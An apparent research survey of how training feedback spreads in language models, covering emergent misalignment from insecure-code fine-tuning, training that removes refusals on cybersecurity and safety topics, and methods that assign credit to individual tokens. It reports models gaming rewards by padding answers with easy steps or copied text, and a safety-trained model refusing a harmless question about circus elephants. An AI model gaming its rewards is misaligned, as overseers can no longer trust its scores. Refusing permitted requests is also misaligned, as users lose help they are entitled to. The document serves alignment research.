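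One study counted emergent misalignment only where the model fine-tuned on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one fine-tuned on secure code, since any fine-tuning can do some damage. By this standard, 28% of the combinations of model and seed showed it. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both seeds. Results for smaller models are less consistent. GPT-OSS-20B showed no such effect in this study, but He et al. had produced emergent misalignment in the same model with insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was among the most affected models in the original emergent misalignment study. The training recipe and the test questions evidently matter as well as size.

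In most affected cases, the models had learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour became measurably worse. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and looked for the last one without a significant alignment loss. This copy had learned at least 90% of the task in five of the seven affected cases, and 75% and 87% in the other two. GPT-4o's training service provides no intermediate copies, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and the alignment gap between the secure and insecure versions fell from 2.38 to 0.56 on a ten-point scale.

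These results seem to conflict with the finding that the general solution is easier to learn, because an easier solution should appear first. Part of the explanation may be that the test misses small changes. A copy counted as safe if its 720 completions were not significantly worse, so it could have changed slightly and still passed. Nadaf detected a push towards misaligned answers at the first training step. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Schreiber and Goldstein report that one of their early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke it.

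Early stopping did not prevent misalignment in models trained on reckless medical answers. All 12 models showed significant misalignment, typically when they had learned about 39% of the task, and no copy that had learned at least 90% of the task was free of it. Some of this misalignment is the trained behaviour itself, since a model that gives dangerous medical advice will also do badly on questions about human safety. On a separate test of truthfulness, which is further from the training task, seven models became less truthful. Early stopping prevented this in four of the six cases examined while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

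This evidence suggests that a fault is easiest to isolate when it has little in common with the behaviour that should stay the same. Bigotry seems to have little in common with Python. It has much more in common with respectful discussion of ethnic groups, and stopping training early may not separate those two.

Harmful examples would also have a weaker effect in real training, where they are mixed with harmless ones. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Minder and colleagues object that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic as a stand-in for full training, and recommend mixing in harmless data. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, a quarter of the health advice had to be wrong before the model became misaligned, and three-quarters of the code had to be insecure. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on 120 examples of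 secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers, and a similar amount of good health advice worked nearly as well. But retraining on health advice suppressed the broad misbehaviour more thoroughly than the insecure coding that had caused it, leaving the model more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

### Behavioural couplings

The side effects of fine-tuning also depend on a model's earlier training data. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such side effects deliberately. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated habits. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents about Ducky didn't make the models do either. But when the team then fine-tuned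 the models only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began urging users to let their friendships go.

Across three such characters and two models, the untrained habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. It never appeared in models that were not given the documents. The link was also specific to the habits the documents described. When the team fine-tuned one of the models on a similar habit that the documents did not describe, such as explaining science like a schoolteacher, the untrained habit appeared in at most 10% of answers.

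Fine-tuning on one habit can also change another that is linked to it only through a third. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers, though no document had mentioned ducks and whisky together. A developer could therefore miss such a link when searching the training data for documents that mention both habits. If a model's pretraining text often attributes bigotry to people with a certain coding style or sense of humour, feedback on the bigotry might affect that style or humour too. The experiment used artificial characters and few documents, so the size of such effects in ordinary pretraining is unknown.

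### From rewarded faults to penalised ones

Almost all of these experiments reward bad outputs, and they show that narrow lessons can spread. A rater who marks down the sorting script is instead penalising a bad output, and the worry is that this will damage good code. The first-order formula for shared weights suggests that if rewarding bigoted comments would strengthen a toxic persona, penalising them should weaken it and make bigotry rarer in emails and stories, which would be a desirable spread. The sorting code would suffer only if it relied on the same components, and the persona experiments did not measure whether ordinary code does. The squeezing effect also means that a penalty is not simply a reward in reverse.

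Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, come closer by using only penalties, which they applied to a model's refusals on one subject before measuring its refusals on others. Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), resembles DPO without a preferred response. The table gives the percentage of requests refused before and after training, along with percentage accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

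| Model, and subject of penalised refusals | Refuses: cybersecurity | Refuses: safety | Refuses: bias | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67 → 6 | 94 → 64 | 96.5 → 94.5 | 59.7 → 59.4 |
| Mistral, safety | 67 → 10 | 94 → 36.6 | 96.5 → 39.5 | 59.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93 → 10 | 98 → 91 | 100 → 94.5 | 71.7 → 71.5 |
| Qwen, safety | 93 → 13 | 98 → 18.3 | 100 → 62 | 71.7 → 71.5 |

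The penalty spread to related subjects but hardly affected general knowledge. The penalty on safety refusals spread furthest, and in Mistral the internal representation of safety requests also overlapped broadly with those of the other subjects. However, Mushtaq and colleagues chose which copies of the model to test partly by requiring that MMLU accuracy had barely fallen, so selection partly explains the stable scores. Refusals on different subjects also tend to use similar wording, so a penalty can easily spread between them, whereas an insult and a sorting function share no such wording.

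Two other experiments suggest that a penalty on one behaviour can leave another intact. Hahm and colleagues used NPO to penalise the unwanted habit in each pair before fine-tuning on the wanted one. The models still learned the wanted habit, and the unwanted one never appeared. The researchers had to know beforehand that the two habits were linked. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on insecure code while using DPO to penalise answers that a copy of the model had judged unethical. Its accuracy on the coding task was almost the same as without the penalty. But every training step also trained the model directly on that task, which could have repaired any damage from the penalty.

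Spillover too small to matter to a user can still be detectable. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on coding with DPO. They then gave it unrelated prompts on which the original model had been almost undecided between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket". A fresh copy of the original model, trained only on 5,664 of these one-word choices, solved 51.2% of the problems on a coding test. A control trained on the same words matched to the wrong prompts solved 45.9%. The coding feedback had therefore altered ordinary word choices systematically, though only on prompts selected because a tiny change could tip them.

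A direct test would begin with a model that sometimes adds bigoted comments to working code. Researchers would penalise those responses in one copy of the model and the same number of responses with polite comments in another. In a third copy, they would penalise the same number of responses chosen at random, to show how much damage any penalty does. They would compare how often each copy's code passes its tests, how many useful comments it writes, how readily it discusses ethnic groups, and how often it writes bigotry in emails and stories. Another version could adapt Betley and colleagues' control by penalising the same bigoted comments when a user had asked for them as test data. The test would need large models and several random seeds, because the insecure-code results vary so much with model size and seed.

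No published study appears to have run this test. The closest coding experiment is Korbak and colleagues' work on badly formatted Python, which used very small models.

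## Trials of feedback that marks the faulty part

A rater could highlight just the insulting comment in the sorting response instead of marking the whole response as bad. Training can then score each stretch of text separately and penalise only the highlighted tokens. Several teams have tried this with sentences, reasoning steps or phrases. Others have had someone repair the faulty part, then trained the model on the original and repaired versions as a preference pair.

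### How a highlight changes the update

In the earlier group of four responses to the sorting request, three are clean and have 65 tokens each. The fourth has 80 tokens, 15 of which make up the insult, and GRPO gives all 80 an advantage of −1.732. If each token instead had its own score, −1 inside the highlight and 0 elsewhere, training could compare that score with the scores of all 275 tokens in the group. The mean would be −0.055 and the standard deviation 0.227, so each token of the insult would get −4.16 and every other token would get +0.24, including the correct code in the offending response. If that code used a heap, training would make heaps slightly more likely, whereas a single score for the whole response would make them less likely.

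Over enough samples, the effect of a single score cancels out on irrelevant tokens, so highlighting the fault mainly removes noise there. Highlighting helps more when the fault tends to accompany something harmless. If a model writes insults in code comments, for example, a single score would discourage comments in general. If only the insulting words are penalised, and the highlight starts after the symbol that opens the comment, opening a comment carries no penalty.

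This last benefit depends on the algorithm. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also counts later penalties against earlier tokens, usually at a discount. With a discount of 5% per token, a token 20 places before the penalised one receives 36% of the penalty. The code below the comment is unaffected, since penalties only count against earlier tokens, but the decision to open the comment is penalised. Penalising earlier tokens can also be right. A model that adopts a sneering tone in its first line makes an insult more likely further down, and a penalty applied only to the insult would not discourage that tone.

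### Rewards for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of local rewards in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue sentences from the web that tend to provoke toxic text, and scored the toxicity with Perspective API. One version received a single reward at the end of each continuation, while the other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. Apart from a constant, these differences add up to the single reward, so the two versions differed only in where the reward arrived.

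Rewarding each sentence separately reduced toxicity more than a single reward for the whole continuation, and harmed fluency less. The team scored the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt, and the average fell from 0.192 in the original model to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the single reward but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards. However, the continuations were at most 48 tokens long, and the same classifier, Perspective API, supplied the rewards and graded the results. Perspective API overrates the toxicity of harmless sentences about gay people, and the team did not check whether the model had started to avoid such subjects.

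In a second experiment, on long answers to factual questions, Wu and colleagues had annotators record the kind of error as well as its location. The annotators marked part of a sentence for irrelevant or repetitive text and the whole sentence for a false statement. The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and compared the result with ordinary RLHF, which used the same annotators' preferences between whole answers.

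Ordinary RLHF raised the share of sentences that the reward model judged free of factual errors from 74.9% to 78.1%. But the share of sentence parts judged relevant fell from 51.3% to 48.2%, a side effect that can happen when one score covers the whole answer. With separate rewards, the share of sentences judged free of factual errors rose to 81.6% and relevance stayed at 51.3%. The difference was less clear when people compared whole answers. They preferred the model trained on separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary RLHF model in 24.5%, and called the rest ties.

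Someone rating the sorting function could likewise mark the comment under "bigotry" and mark nothing under "code quality". That would give the training procedure more information than a highlight alone, though the reward model for bigotry could still learn to penalise mentions of an ethnic group.

### Marks on reasoning steps

Highlighting by hand is slow, so *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with 70 or 72 billion parameters instead. The model reads each solution to a mathematics problem four times and lists the wrong steps, and a vote settles disagreements between the readings. Each token receives a reward of 2 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and tokens in a wrong step lose 1. CAPO then compares each token's reward with those of all the others in the group, as in the calculation for the sorting function.

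Whether CAPO would penalise the sorting code depends on what replaces the final answer. If the rater's verdict on the whole response replaces it, each token in the clean responses gets a reward of 2, each token of code in the offending response gets 0 and each token of the insult gets −1. The advantages are then +0.63, −1.34 and −2.33, so the correct code still gets more than half the insult's penalty. If a test of the program replaces it instead, every token gets 2 except those in the insult, which get 1. The advantages are then +0.24 and −4.16, as before. CAPO would therefore suit this example best with automatic tests for the code and a separate judge for the comments.

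Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% over four mathematics benchmarks with CAPO, compared with 31.2% with ordinary GRPO. Half of that gain comes from a benchmark with only 30 problems. Three smaller models gained between 1.7 and 2.3 points with the voting rule that worked best for each. On three tests of general reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B did no better with CAPO than with GRPO. The judge was about ten times the size of Qwen2.5-7B, so its marks carried mathematical knowledge that a right-or-wrong score does not. Some of the gain may come from that knowledge rather than from penalising the faulty part more precisely.

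Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) used no judge in *Beyond Uniform Credit*. They blanked out one calculation or sentence of a solution at a time and measured how far the probability of the model's final answer fell. The parts with the greatest effect got up to four times the usual weight in the update, and those with the least got half. Three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, than they did when trained with a standard variant of GRPO. Only the largest of these gains was statistically significant at the end of training. Reversing the weights made all three models worse than the standard variant did, which is better evidence for the method.

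Khandoga and colleagues examined 13,737 parts of model-written solutions and found that, for 3.5% of them, blanking out the text made the model's answer more likely. They call these parts distractors and argue that giving every token equal credit reinforces harmful text. Their data support this only weakly, because the answer was whatever the model had written, right or wrong, and 76% of the distractors came from solutions with wrong answers. Text that makes a wrong answer less likely may be sound reasoning. They also suggest that distractors are associated with failed solutions, but 83% of all the parts came from failed solutions, so distractors made up a slightly larger share of the parts in successful ones.

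This method would not find the insult in the sorting function. Blanking out a comment hardly changes the probability of the code below it, so the insult would get a low weight. To find it, a developer would have to blank out each part and see how the rater's score changed, which is close to what Wu and colleagues did with toxicity. The weighting method also failed to help with Python. Its best pass rate on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, was 53.7%, compared with 54.2% for the standard variant. Khandoga and colleagues point out that a program works only if many parts are right at once, and that their software looked for arithmetic and ignored loops and conditions.

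### From a written critique to marked phrases

A human reviewer is more likely to write "the sort is fine, but the comment is racist" than to highlight tokens. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts such critiques into rewards for individual tokens. GPT-4o reasoned about a response, wrote a critique, and quoted the good and poor phrases it referred to. A smaller model learned to do the same and served as the reward model. Each token in a good phrase gets +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO then trains the language model on these rewards.

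On four tests of Python programming, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved an average of 66.1% of problems after training with feedback that marked the faulty text, compared with 62.5% after PPO with a single score and 61.1% before training. The marked feedback also led to better results than PPO with a single score on summarising Reddit posts and answering general questions. When GPT-4o made the marks without first writing out its reasoning, the programming average was 59.2%, lower than before training. Marking the wrong text can therefore do more harm than giving a single score.

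Marking more tokens does not necessarily help either. GPT-4o's reasoned marks covered about 30% of the tokens in the summaries. When the team marked about 70% of the tokens, the trained model's summaries matched the reference summaries less well than those from a model trained with ordinary PPO. Many of the extra marks were on function words such as "the" and "of".

The learned reward model was much better at finding faults in code than in prose. In code, 84% of the tokens it marked as poor were also marked by GPT-4o, and it found 71% of the tokens GPT-4o marked. On general questions, the figures were 46% and 22%. An insulting code comment is prose inside a program, so either pair of figures might apply to it.

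### Repaired pairs

The rater could also rewrite the comment, leave the code alone and label the repaired response as the better one. The original and repaired responses then differ only in the comment, so this pair shows what was wrong more clearly than any other. But because of gradient entanglement, DPO is most likely to reduce the probability of the good response when the two responses are this similar.

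D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested repaired pairs. They sampled 32,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, revise each one as lightly as possible, a method they call CLAIR. For comparison, they made a second set of pairs by having GPT-4-turbo choose between two Llama responses, and a third by having it write the preferred response from scratch. They trained Llama on each set and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change in its score, in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints. The June and August versions of the benchmark have different questions.

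| Preferred response | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light revision (CLAIR) | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Better of two Llama responses | +0.6 | +2.7 | +0.0 | +2.2 |
| Written from scratch | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |

The DPO results only partly support the theory. On the June questions, the light revisions did worse than the pairs of Llama responses, as the theory predicts, but on the August questions the two did equally well. The responses written from scratch did the most damage, though they had much less in common with the rejected responses than the revisions did. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences, which DPO learns along with the relevant ones. For DPO, then, similarity may be a smaller problem than irrelevant differences.

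APO-zero, the team's alternative to DPO, made the revised pairs the best of the three sets on both versions of the benchmark. Its loss has one term that rewards the preferred response and another that penalises the rejected one:

loss = −σ(r₊) + σ(r₋).

Here r₊ is β times the change in the preferred response's log-probability since the start of training, and r₋ is the same quantity for the rejected response. DPO always pushes on the two responses with equal strength. In APO-zero, each push is proportional to σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is 0.25 at the start and shrinks as that response's probability moves away from its starting value.

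In the earlier example where both responses fell, the squared gradient lengths were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 5. The preferred response at first changes in proportion to 0.25 × 4 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.25, so it falls, as it does under DPO. If training brings r₊ to −0.5 and r₋ to −2 while the gradients stay the same, the strengths become 0.235 and 0.105, and the change becomes 0.235 × 4 − 0.105 × 5 = +0.42. The preferred response then begins to recover because the penalty on the rejected one has weakened, whereas under DPO it would continue to fall. The team saw a similar pattern in held-out pairs, where DPO first behaved like APO-zero and later like a variant that deliberately lowers both responses.

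CLAIR is only a loose test of the sorting example, however. GPT-4-turbo improved clarity, correctness and engagement together, and its revisions differed from the originals by an average of 1,108 characters. The pairs of Llama responses differed by 1,258, so the revised pairs were not much more alike. A pair that differs in a single comment would be far more similar, which might increase the danger that the theory describes. The benchmark also measures general ability, so it can't show whether a particular fault has gone.

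### Ignoring the shared tokens

Another way to protect the code is to leave it out of the comparison. Yuan and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a version of DPO that learns a weight for every token, counts only tokens whose weight is above a threshold, and adds a penalty for each token counted. Ideally, this would count only the comment in the repaired pair. The sorting line below it would then not contribute to the loss, which would remove the net penalty on that line.

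They support the idea with a theorem about one-token responses. If only the last layer of the network is trained and the model assigns several tokens equal probability, the gradients of the two responses point in opposing directions, so the preferred token becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. But when Razin and colleagues trained a whole network to prefer "No" to "Never", each a single token, the probability of "No" still collapsed. So leaving out the shared code would protect it from direct penalties, but would not guarantee that the polite comment becomes more likely.

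In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) trained such masks with GPT-2 Large, using pairs of film reviews in which the more positive review was preferred. A small added network read the original model's internal activity and gave each token a weight, which was often zero. The mask left out about 80% of tokens at first, but as few as 20% by the end of training. Training with a simpler mask, calculated directly from the model's activity, produced more positive reviews than DPO at a moderate amount of drift from the original model.

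Another weakness of learned masks is that they receive no information about why one response is better. A learned mask gives weight to any tokens that help tell the responses apart, which could include a variable name if the responses differ in several ways. Labels avoid this problem. In *Mask-DPO* (2025), an annotation model checks the facts in each sentence, and training ignores the correct sentences in the rejected response and the incorrect ones in the preferred response. A repaired pair needs no labels, because an ordinary text comparison shows which tokens changed.

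### Faults without a location

Some faults are hard to mark because they are spread across a response. Suppose a user asks for a function that scores loan applications, and the model writes one that deducts points from applicants of a particular ethnicity. The bigotry is in the function's logic, with no insult to highlight. A rater could highlight the deduction, but the fault also depends on the line that reads the applicant's ethnicity and the threshold that turns a low score into a refusal. A lender might need to read ethnicity to check its decisions for discrimination, and almost any scoring function needs a threshold. If the function uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, every line may look harmless. The rater can then only mark the whole function, which penalises the correct code along with the fault.

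Omissions are also hard to mark, since missing text has no tokens. When answers left out information, Wu and colleagues had to score the whole answer. Wang and colleagues describe a program that should have tried joining two strings of brackets in both orders but never did. Their reward model marked a loop in the program as the error, and in this case training then fixed the program. But such a mark could also make the model less likely to write a useful loop.

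### Cost, gaming and spillover

Marking errors takes more work than comparing answers. Wu and colleagues report that annotators took about six minutes per question either to mark the errors in one answer or to compare four. Annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, though they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. Automatic methods save human time but need more computation. The extra runs with blanked-out text made Khandoga and colleagues' training 32% to 74% slower.

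A model can also learn to earn reward from this feedback without doing the task well. When Xie and colleagues made the penalty for a wrong step too large, the model wrote long series of easy, correct steps, and its average reward per token rose while its accuracy fell. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 19.1% to 15.1% on one set of competition problems and from 23.9% to 16.6% on another. Using separate rewards for separate faults can help, because one reward can discourage the model from exploiting another. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, their model copied long passages from its sources, which raised its score for completeness. A sorting model that lost points only for marked comments could similarly pad its code with bland comments.

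Feedback on one part of a model's output may leave the same fault in another. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) scores a model's reasoning separately from its final answer. In one test, training on both scores cut the rate of unsafe reasoning from 77.3% to 8.0% and of unsafe answers from 53.4% to 1.3%. When the training did not score reasoning, the reasoning remained unsafe in 50.0% of cases on one benchmark and in 29.0% to 40.3% on two others. Likewise, marking a bigoted comment in Python code may do little to stop the model from writing bigotry in emails.

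Even a perfect highlight doesn't confine the change to the highlighted words, because the same weights produce all of the model's text. In the first-order formula for spillover, the effect of a penalised response is a sum with one term for each of its tokens. Highlighting the comment removes the penalties on the code, but the terms for the insult remain, and they grow if its advantage goes from −1.73 to −4.16. These terms affect any text whose gradient overlaps with the insult's. Sorting code probably overlaps very little, but polite comments and respectful sentences about the same ethnic group may overlap a good deal. The squeezing effect also remains, because it occurs even when only the slur is penalised.

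## Trials of feedback that gives the reason in words

Highlighting the insulting comment shows where the fault is, but not what is wrong with it. A reviewer who writes "the code is right, the comment is bigoted" explains most of this. A rating of good or bad can only distinguish two cases, however carefully the rater read the response.

The sentence can be short because a large model has already learned a concept of bigotry from pretraining, one that covers emails and jokes as well as Python comments. The feedback therefore works only as well as that concept. If a model associates African-American English with abuse, a complaint about bigotry may also train it to avoid the dialect.

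A capable model can usually act on a written criticism as soon as it reads it in a conversation, but it is harder to get the same behaviour when nobody has complained. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations containing criticism improved a model's second attempt, after the criticism, but hardly improved its first. Developers have tried to get the improved behaviour without criticism by training the model to imitate a revised response, comparing its predictions with and without the criticism, and training it on text that explains why a behaviour is right.

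### Imitating a revised response

In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) asked people to criticise faulty Python programs written by a language model with 6.1 billion parameters. One such program summed every element of a list when the task called for every other one. A second model used the criticism to rewrite the programs, and the team kept rewrites that passed the tests. They then trained the first model on 78 of these rewrites, a method they call Imitation Learning from Language Feedback.

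The trained model solved 36% of the test problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, on the first attempt, compared with 26% before this training. A copy trained on the benchmark's own reference solutions solved 22%, although those solutions were also correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewrites worked better because they were closer to what the model would have written anyway, so training on them had to change the weights less. A light rewrite also helps training target the error, because it keeps the correct lines and nothing penalises them.

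However, the final training step leaves out the criticism. It trains the model only on a request and a good program, so the update would be the same if someone had written that program without criticising anything. The insult in the sorting script would become less likely only because the clean version became more likely.

Anthropic applied the same idea to harmful text. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The criticism and rewriting were repeated up to four times per prompt, drawing from 16 principles. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. One instruction was to remove anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", which would cover the insult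 in the sorting script.

Each round of rewriting made the answers less harmful but also less helpful, according to models trained on human preferences. Some of the lost helpfulness is appropriate, because a good reply doesn't help someone hack a neighbour's wifi. In the team's example, the rewrite replaces the whole answer with a warning. A sorting script needs a much narrower edit. The scores don't show whether the rewrites kept sound content next to the harmful part.

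The written reason mattered less for large models than for small ones. When Bai and colleagues skipped the criticism and asked directly for a rewrite, small models produced more harmful text, but large models did about as well as they had with the criticism. The largest model's rewrites were an improvement even though its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. The request for a rewrite already listed the kinds of harm to remove, which may have been enough for a capable model.

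### How self-distillation assigns blame

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses the feedback to score the response that the model has already written. The model answers a request, and a person or program supplies feedback. The system then adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model reread its original answer. It generates no new text at this stage. At each position, it records the probability the model now gives to each possible next token, and compares this with the probability it gave before seeing the feedback:

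signal = log (probability with the feedback / probability without it).

This replaces the advantage in the policy gradient. In the earlier example, the model could choose among three tokens after a comment mark. Suppose the reviewer's sentence makes the model almost certain to avoid the slur and changes nothing else.

| Token | Without the feedback | With the feedback | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
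| "Sort", first word of a comment | 0.700 | 0.736 | +0.05 |
| "Return", first word of a comment | 0.250 | 0.263 | +0.05 |
| Slur, first word of a comment | 0.050 | 0.001 | −3.91 |
| Colon after the function header | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Opening of a heap sort | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

GRPO gave every token of the offending response an advantage of −1.732, including the correct content about the colon and the heap. SDPO gives that content no penalty, and nobody has to mark where the insult is. Text2Grad also starts from a written critique but converts it into scores for phrases, whereas SDPO uses the critique's wording directly to change the model's predictions.

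Self-distillation also affects the alternatives to the slur differently than a penalty does. A penalty on the slur alone had cut the probability of "Return" to 0.18. SDPO's loss is lowest when the model's predictions without the feedback match its predictions with it, so the target for "Return" is 0.263. The training signal also fades as the two sets of predictions converge, unlike the push from gradient ascent. Changes to shared weights can still spill over into other predictions.

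In a small demonstration of the method, Hübotter and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and then gave the feedback "Don't include n." The model was not shown a corrected version, but the signal was still strongly negative at the mistake, where the code set the end of the range, and close to zero over most of the answer.

The predictions made with the feedback come from a copy of the model that changes slowly during training. When the team used the current model instead, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on a programming test was 36.1%, compared with about 50% for the slowly changing copies.

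### What it gained, and why

On competitive programming problems, where the feedback was error messages and failed tests, SDPO raised the Qwen model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO reached 41.2% and needed four times as many generated answers to get there. The final check included tests that training had not used, but both methods were trained and tested on the same 131 problems, so these figures don't show how well the models would do on new problems.

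SDPO also averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, against 66.6% for GRPO. Those tasks supplied no written feedback, so the system showed the model one of its own successful attempts instead. But GRPO did better on biology with both models tested, and on tool use with one of them.

Targeting individual tokens explains only part of SDPO's improvement over GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in a response the same averaged signal, as GRPO does. An error message evidently helps even when the training signal doesn't single out the faulty tokens. Giving each token its own signal improved results further.

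The experiment also tested whether training on programming affected instruction following, answers to difficult requests, creative writing and general knowledge. The average score was 43.5 before training, 42.4 after SDPO and 41.8 after GRPO. Creative writing scores fell from 13.7 to 11.1 with SDPO and to 10.8 with GRPO. Written feedback therefore protected these abilities slightly better than GRPO did, but most of the loss remained.

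SDPO depends on the model's ability to use criticism. It did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its lead grew with model size up to 8 billion, the largest tested. Today's leading models are far better at understanding feedback, so SDPO may work better on them than it did in these tests.

Song and colleagues use "self-distillation" to mean something closer to revising and imitating. Their model answers, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes good second answers more likely as responses to the original request, without the critique. How much the model learns depends on the baseline used to calculate each revision's advantage. Suppose one of four first attempts is clean, and after criticism all four revisions are. If the baseline is the average revision, every revision has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. Using the average first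 attempt instead gives each revision an advantage of 0.75. That advantage applies to the whole revision, so training reinforces the sorting code along with the polite comment.

A second method in the same paper trains the model to predict the critique from the request and the answer. Both methods beat GRPO on logic puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. Like SDPO's tests, these tests measured how good the answers were and did not involve harmful content.

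### When the feedback blames correct text

The table for the sorting script rests on the assumption that the reviewer's sentence would not change how the model evaluates the code, but work on mathematics suggests that this may be too optimistic. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, varied only the feedback and kept the rest of the method fixed. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a much larger model criticised its solutions.

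When the feedback was a correct reference solution, almost every token got a negative signal, even in a solution with no mistakes. The reference used different steps and notation, so the model would have phrased everything differently if it had seen the reference. Other feedback went through the model's own solution step by step, copying the correct steps and rewriting the faulty one. With this feedback, the correct steps got a positive signal, and the negative signal fell mainly just after the mistake.

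When the critic wrote "This step is correct" without repeating the step, the correct text again received a negative signal. The reviewer's sentence about the sorting script approves the code in the same way, so it is likely to have the same problem. In the example about the numbers up to n, an instruction alone left the correct code intact, perhaps because a one-line function can be written in few other ways. A longer script can vary more, so it would be safer for the feedback to quote the whole script, with a polite comment in place of the insult.

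SDPO's usual practice may have a related weakness. When a group contains a successful attempt, the system shows it to the model as the correct solution. If that attempt calls Python's built-in sort, the model will probably give the heap a lower probability when it rereads its own answer, and training will partly penalise the heap. Adding the model's original attempt to the feedback is not a simple fix, because Hübotter and colleagues found that it made the model repeat itself more, and accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. Kara and Ersoy avoid this by leaving the faulty step out of the text they repeat.

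The step-by-step critique also produced the most accurate model, at 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for reference solutions and 19.7% for GRPO. These figures are weak evidence because the test had 30 problems and each figure comes from the saved copy of the model that did best on them.

In May 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues raised a more general objection in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*. They prove that, under an assumption about how the two sets of predictions are related, SDPO's signals add up to a measure of how strongly the response and the feedback are associated. A token can be associated with the feedback without having contributed anything. In one programming answer, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

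A correction called CREDIT pairs the same response and feedback with an unrelated request. A token that stays likely under that request probably has little to do with the problem, so the method subtracts a tenth of the token's log-probability under that request from the signal. Average accuracy on science and tool use rose from 66.0% to 67.0% for the Qwen model and from 63.8% to 68.2% for a model called OLMo. More than half of OLMo's gain came from biology, where the margins of error were over 11 points either way. Subtracting much more than a tenth made the results worse.

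The objection matters for the sorting script, because a complaint about bigotry might make the model less likely to write any comment, or to mention any ethnic group. But the correction fits this fault poorly, because a slur is wrong whatever the user asked for, while whether an algorithm is right depends on the problem. If the model given the feedback also assigns the slur a probability of 0.001 under the unrelated request, CREDIT weakens the signal against the slur from −3.91 to −3.22. Shen and colleagues tested only programming, science and tool use, so nobody knows how much this would matter.

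Irrelevant feedback seems to do little harm. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a user's next message as the feedback for SDPO. In one example, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked what 27 times 4 is, and the signals on the email were close to zero.

### Tests on harmful requests

In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation on harmful content, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images and text. The model reread its answers alongside a written safety policy instead of criticism of a particular answer. The policy explained which requests are risky and how to respond to them.

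The model became much safer but much less helpful. On one test, a judge compared its answers with those of the original model, so a score of 50 means no change. Safety rose to 64.5 and helpfulness fell to 25.0. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and called them abusive. The retrained model refused and offered to talk about elephant welfare instead. Its answers were also generally shorter and more uniform.

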